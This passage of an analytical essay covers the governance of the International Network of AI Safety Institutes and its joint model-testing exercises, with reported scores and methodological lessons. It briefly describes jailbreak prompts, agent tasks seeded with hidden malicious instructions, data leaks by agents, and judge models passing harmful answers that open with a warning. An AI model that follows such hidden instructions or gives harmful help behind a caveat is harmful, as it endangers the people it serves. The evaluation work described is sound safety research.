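The mixed model of permanent and rotating seats is a sensible compromise. The permanent seats would preserve knowledge between meetings, and the rotating ones would keep two countries from running the whole network. Its weakness is that it assumes the permanent members will stay committed. The Future Society warned that political shifts could lead institutes to stop collaborating, and the American institute received a new name and mandate seven months after the network's launch. Long, renewable terms would have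 offered much of the same continuity and let the members respond to such a change.

### From an American chair to a British coordinator

In San Francisco the US institute became the network's "inaugural Chair", which implied that other chairs would follow. NIST announced that the members would use the San Francisco meeting to discuss governance, structure and when to meet, but they do not appear to have published any result. No charter, voting rule or common budget seems to be public, and the network has not announced a secretariat.

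It is also unclear when and how the American chairmanship ended. The UK government announced on 9 December 2025 that the UK was becoming Network Coordinator after the San Diego meeting. Hersey and Yoo had reported the appointment a day earlier. The British announcement does not mention the chair, so the new role may have replaced it, or the chair may already have lapsed. The American hosts do not seem to have explained the change either.

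In February 2026 NIST described CAISI as the network's founder, a participant and the host of the San Diego meeting, but not as the chair. NIST added that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Calling CAISI the founder is somewhat generous to the United States, since eleven governments had agreed on the idea in Seoul. J-AISI (2026), the Japanese institute, instead credits the United States with initiating the launch and names the UK as the current coordinator.

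"Coordinator" sounds more modest than "chair", and the duties made public so far are mostly practical. UK AISI wrote in February 2026 that it would lead in turning the members' discussions into detailed guidance. It referred to the UK's role "in 2026", which may mean a one-year term. The members do not appear to have named a coordinator for 2027 or explained how they would choose one.

Of the proposed models, the UK's appointment is closest to a secretariat inside a single institute. It also fits CSIS's idea that the members who contribute most should lead. The UK had the largest budget, and a few weeks before the appointment, Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) described its institute as leading or co-leading many of the network's activities. But the members have not said they chose the UK for this reason. The American government's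 declining interest in AI safety could explain the change just as well.

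## How should the members divide the work and test models together?

CSIS thought it was too early in 2024 to give members fixed roles, because most institutes were only months old and some did not exist yet. By default, all members shared responsibility equally, which encouraged everyone to take part but could waste time and put new institutes in charge of projects before they were ready. CSIS therefore wanted to divide the work by comparative advantage in expertise, capacity and funding. The US, the UK and Singapore would do more at first, members such as Kenya and Australia would contribute in more specialised ways, and the roles would change as the institutes matured.

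Economists use "comparative advantage" a little differently, to mean the work a member can do while giving up the least other work, so even the weakest member has one. Language is the obvious example for the network, since Kenya's experts can judge an answer in Kiswahili more easily than American ones can. CSIS did not mention languages, but the members later divided much of the work by language.

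CSIS suggested starting with research exchanges, which take relatively few resources, and leaving joint tools for later. Two members had already released their own software for running evaluations on language models, the UK with Inspect and Singapore with Project Moonshot. The network would therefore have to make results from different tools comparable, whatever it built later.

### Working groups and joint funding

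Adan and colleagues proposed dividing the work by subject. Each working group would include only members with an interest and some expertise in its topic, so that the ten governments wouldn't be limited to what the least interested among them would accept. Standing groups would work indefinitely on priorities such as monitoring AI harms and incidents. Project groups would each produce one thing, such as a new evaluation, within a fixed term. Adan and colleagues thought project groups were a good way to try working with Chinese research institutions or AI companies, because a failed collaboration would end with the project.

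They also proposed joint funding to pay for these groups and let members with small budgets take part. Companies and philanthropies could sponsor particular projects if the network had strong transparency rules. The network does not appear to have created such a fund. The synthetic-content pledges of 2024 were separate commitments by governments and foundations.

The network started with something like standing groups. Slides by South Korea's AI safety institute list the three topics of the San Francisco meeting as the network's tracks of work. According to the same slides, the network's chair was undecided from the Paris summit in February 2025 until July. The testing track finished a large exercise in that period, so technical work could evidently continue without settled leadership.

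### What could members safely share?

Adan and colleagues listed four types of information that carry very little risk if shared, adapting their examples from a forthcoming paper by a researcher named Thurnherr:

| Type of information | Examples |
|---|---|
| Institutional lessons and strategy | how a government set up its institute, and what it hopes to achieve |
| Evaluation standards | which models to test, and for what |
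| Evaluation infrastructure | software for running tests |
| Incident definitions | what counts as an AI incident worth attention |

Test results are harder to share. If members exchanged some of them, every institute, including those that could not test the models themselves, would understand the risks better, and fewer would repeat the same work. But companies might refuse voluntary tests if they expected the results to be shared widely, and some results concern national security. Adan and colleagues also expected institutes to withhold anything that could help others build more powerful systems, such as details of a model's architecture or techniques for bringing out its full abilities.

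They suggested sharing methods for national security tests only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. For other sensitive material, the network could develop secure channels like those that financial intelligence units use, and perhaps later a clearing house.

### The case against network-wide access to unreleased models

Some companies already gave particular institutes pre-deployment access. Extending it to the whole network would let more institutes test a model before release, save companies from negotiating with each one, and make testing and documentation more consistent. Adan and colleagues nevertheless advised against it for the time being, for several reasons:

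- Technical details could leak through a member with weaker cybersecurity and help others copy dangerous capabilities.
- Companies might not want to give access to a regulator such as the EU's AI Office, and would probably prefer to choose their partners themselves.
- The American and British institutes might not want to share relationships that they had built.
- The network had no means of putting pressure on a company, whereas the US and UK governments had companies within their jurisdiction.

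The point about jurisdiction fits the United States better than the UK, because most of the leading developers are American and several had promised the British institute access anyway. An institute's skills and reputation must therefore matter too. The security argument is stronger. A leaked test result may embarrass a company, but leaked details of a model could help a rival build one, and each additional member with access makes a leak more likely.

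### Three joint testing exercises

The members have published three joint testing exercises, in which several institutes run or analyse the same evaluations:

| | Pilot, autumn 2024 | Safeguards, early 2025 | Agents, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore and UK, one strand each |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | two unnamed models in each strand |
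| Languages | up to 14 | 10 | 9 in Singapore's strand |
| Items | three public benchmarks | up to 699 prompts per language, plus cybersecurity tests | 156 tasks per language, plus 119 cybersecurity tasks |
| Scoring | automatic, against known answers | a judge model, checked by people | judge models and people; automatic for cybersecurity |

The tested models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The more lasting results are about method.

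### How 89.9% became 96.2%

The pilot covered what NIST called general academic knowledge, "closed-domain" hallucinations (invented answers to questions about a given text) and multilingual ability. The institutes knew that the tests for the first two were probably too easy to separate good models. They used them anyway to study the testing procedure, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

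On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American institute reported that the model solved 96.4% of the problems and the British one reported 94.8%, but Singapore's first result was 89.9%. The teams compared code and transcripts and found two causes. They had set different limits on how much the model could write, and their programs extracted its final answer in different ways. Either difference can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong, for instance if the limit cuts the model off before it states the result. With these settings corrected, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2%.

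The reading test produced a larger gap, this time because the teams prompted the model differently and not because of a mistake. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent time refining detailed instructions, while the other two gave it basic ones. The model's F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing parts of an answer, was 82.7% for the US, 77.5% for Singapore and 73.3% for the UK. The American result is closer to the model's best performance, and the British one to what a user might get with a simple question. A government that compared them without knowing the methods would draw the wrong conclusion.

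Only the US institute ran the multilingual test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English. The members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The members followed this advice in their next exercise. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (February 2025) summarises it, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Another language model judged the answers, and each institute then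 had people check the results in one to three languages.

Human reviewers found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with the largest gap for jailbreaking. But on privacy, results in English were up to 14 percentage points worse than in the best other language.

The more useful finding was that the judge model disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. When they disagreed, it was most often because the judge model accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user with a lock of a named person's hair asked about using it for a DNA test. The judge model accepted the reply because it was factual and included a warning, but the reviewers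 thought its tone and detail encouraged the user.

When members divide the work by language, reviewers also need to agree on which jurisdiction's laws and customs apply. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some of the prompts were no longer malicious under those rules.

As part of the exercise, the UK also ran cybersecurity tests of Mistral Large, using a benchmark from France and a public one called Cybench. This time the members applied the pilot's main lesson and agreed on the prompts in advance, which Singapore AISI reported made the results quicker to review.

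### Testing AI agents

The agents exercise, the network's largest, dates from July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the exercise. In Singapore's strand, two models used simulated tools for tasks that could involve fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but contained a hidden malicious instruction or were easy to carry out unsafely.

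The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the smaller one 23%. Some failures involved no harm, because a model could also fail some harmless tasks by refusing or being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks went wrong in execution. France's team concluded that a single pass rate over such different tasks was extremely hard to interpret.

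Canada's team found that the smaller model leaked sensitive information less often in Farsi than in English, with a pass rate 8 percentage points higher. The team thought the model was probably worse in Farsi at following the hidden instructions and running the tools they required, rather than more careful. It therefore expected the model to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

Agents were also harder to judge than answers. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two judge models disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases and were more lenient in most languages.

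The UK led the other strand, which tested two openly released models on 119 cybersecurity puzzles. The UK, the EU and Australia ran the tests, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse them. The stronger model solved about 68% of the puzzles in the easier benchmark and 11% in the harder one. Doubling the amount of text each model could process made almost no difference, so testers could have saved that expense.

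Faults in the test environment mattered more. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One puzzle referred to a file that did not exist, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. The institutes would have missed these faults if they had looked only at the scores.

The report contains an error of this kind. Its detailed analysis shows that Model E did worse when the testers increased the randomness of its output, but the report's recommendations attribute the effect to Model F. UK AISI's summary also names Model F. The advice to adjust such settings for each model is sound whichever model was affected.

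### One test in two laboratories

Singapore and South Korea then studied whether agents leak data during ordinary office work, a question the agents exercise had raised. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested three agents on 12 tasks such as handling refunds and arranging meetings. Each institute built its own test environment, but both used the same agents, judge model and scoring criteria.

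On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one agent completed 35 of 60 runs correctly and safely in Singapore's environment, but only 21 of 60 in South Korea's. Nearly all of the difference was in correctness, as the agent met every safety criterion in 60 runs in Singapore and 59 in South Korea. The two institutes would have agreed that the agent was safe on these tasks but disagreed about how useful it was. Their environments differed in several ways, including the tools, the simulated user and the limits on each run, so these totals alone cannot show which difference mattered.

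This is close to the project group that Adan and colleagues had in mind, with two interested members and one product. The wider division of labour partly matches what CSIS expected, since Singapore and the UK led most of the work and others contributed languages, data sets or analysis. The exception is the United States, which helped lead the pilot and contributed to the cybersecurity tests of early 2025 but is not among the nine participants listed for the agents exercise. It did contribute indirectly, because the testers used CAISI's version of Cybench.

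### From joint tests to written guidance

In February 2026, UK AISI published eight points on which the members agreed:

1. Decide what an evaluation is for before running it.
2. Explain the methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
3. Choose settings that fit the aim, whether that is a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
4. Check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts.
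5. Report each evaluation separately.
6. Make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
7. Give estimates of uncertainty and make tests resemble real use.
8. Consider different languages and cultures.

Most of this is ordinary good research practice, but the pilot had shown that three experienced institutes could get different scores from the same model. The reading test is a very good example of the third point.

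The members also left five questions open. Singapore, Canada and France each published an essay on one of them in July 2026, which UK AISI summarised:

| Open question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems, not just models? | Singapore: identify the relevant risks, build realistic environments, and measure how a system reaches its results |
| What information should evaluators share? | Canada: as much as possible, except sensitive material such as data on weapons or cyberattacks and details of jailbreaks |
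| What should evaluators prioritise? | France: start with the decision that the test will inform, and run light tests before expensive ones |
| Should evaluations use theories of how a capability leads to harm? | no essay |
| How flexible should report templates be? | no essay |

This division of labour is modest because an essay by one institute does not commit the others. Canada's answer is similar to what Adan and colleagues suggested in 2024.

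The most detailed joint text is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the best-practice document that members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026. It guides outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses through defining an objective, choosing existing tests, designing the procedure, writing the code, running the evaluation and looking for errors.

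Much of the advice would have helped in the earlier exercises. Evaluators should begin with a small run, keep full transcripts and compare a judge model's verdicts with people's. They should also avoid refining their prompts on the questions they will use for the final score, since prompts tuned to those questions may make the model look better than it is. As a rule of thumb, the document suggests using a few items for exploration, 70 to 80% for refining the method and 20 to 30% for the reported result.

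The document builds on NIST AI 800-2, the American guidance on the same subject, and refers readers to it for more detail at most steps. The United States thus strongly influenced the network's methods, even though it took little visible part in the later exercises. The network's main addition is advice for outside evaluators, especially on capability elicitation (getting a model to show what it can do).

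The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) excludes red-team testing, tests of agents, the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. Most of the members' joint work in 2025 was on safeguards and agents, so the guidance leaves out the subjects they had studied most. It also doesn't help evaluators decide whether a score is cause for concern, although in San Francisco the members had made a shared approach to interpreting results one of their priorities.

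### Are shared methods worth much without shared access?

No joint exercise is known to have tested an unreleased model. The first two tested openly available models, as did the cybersecurity strand of the third. Seah and colleagues do not say whether the closed model in Singapore's strand had already been released.

This limits the methods as well as the results. Seah and colleagues warn that their findings from two open models may not apply to larger closed ones. They add that a higher text limit, which made no difference in their tests, might help a more capable model. A member without access also can't test a model until it is public, which is too late to influence the decision to release it.

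Shared methods are still useful to that member if another institute has access and passes on its results. The pilot's scores of 89.9% and 96.2%, for example, mean little to someone who doesn't know how the testers obtained them. Companies could also use the shared methods on their own unreleased models. The EU's code of practice requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and the network's guidance could help define what that means in practice.

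Giving every member access therefore seems less urgent than agreeing on what the institutes with access will tell the others. A short, standard report that left out details of the model's design and dangerous techniques would avoid most of the security risks that Adan and colleagues described. Companies would still have to consent, and the members have not yet agreed on a template or promised to share such results.
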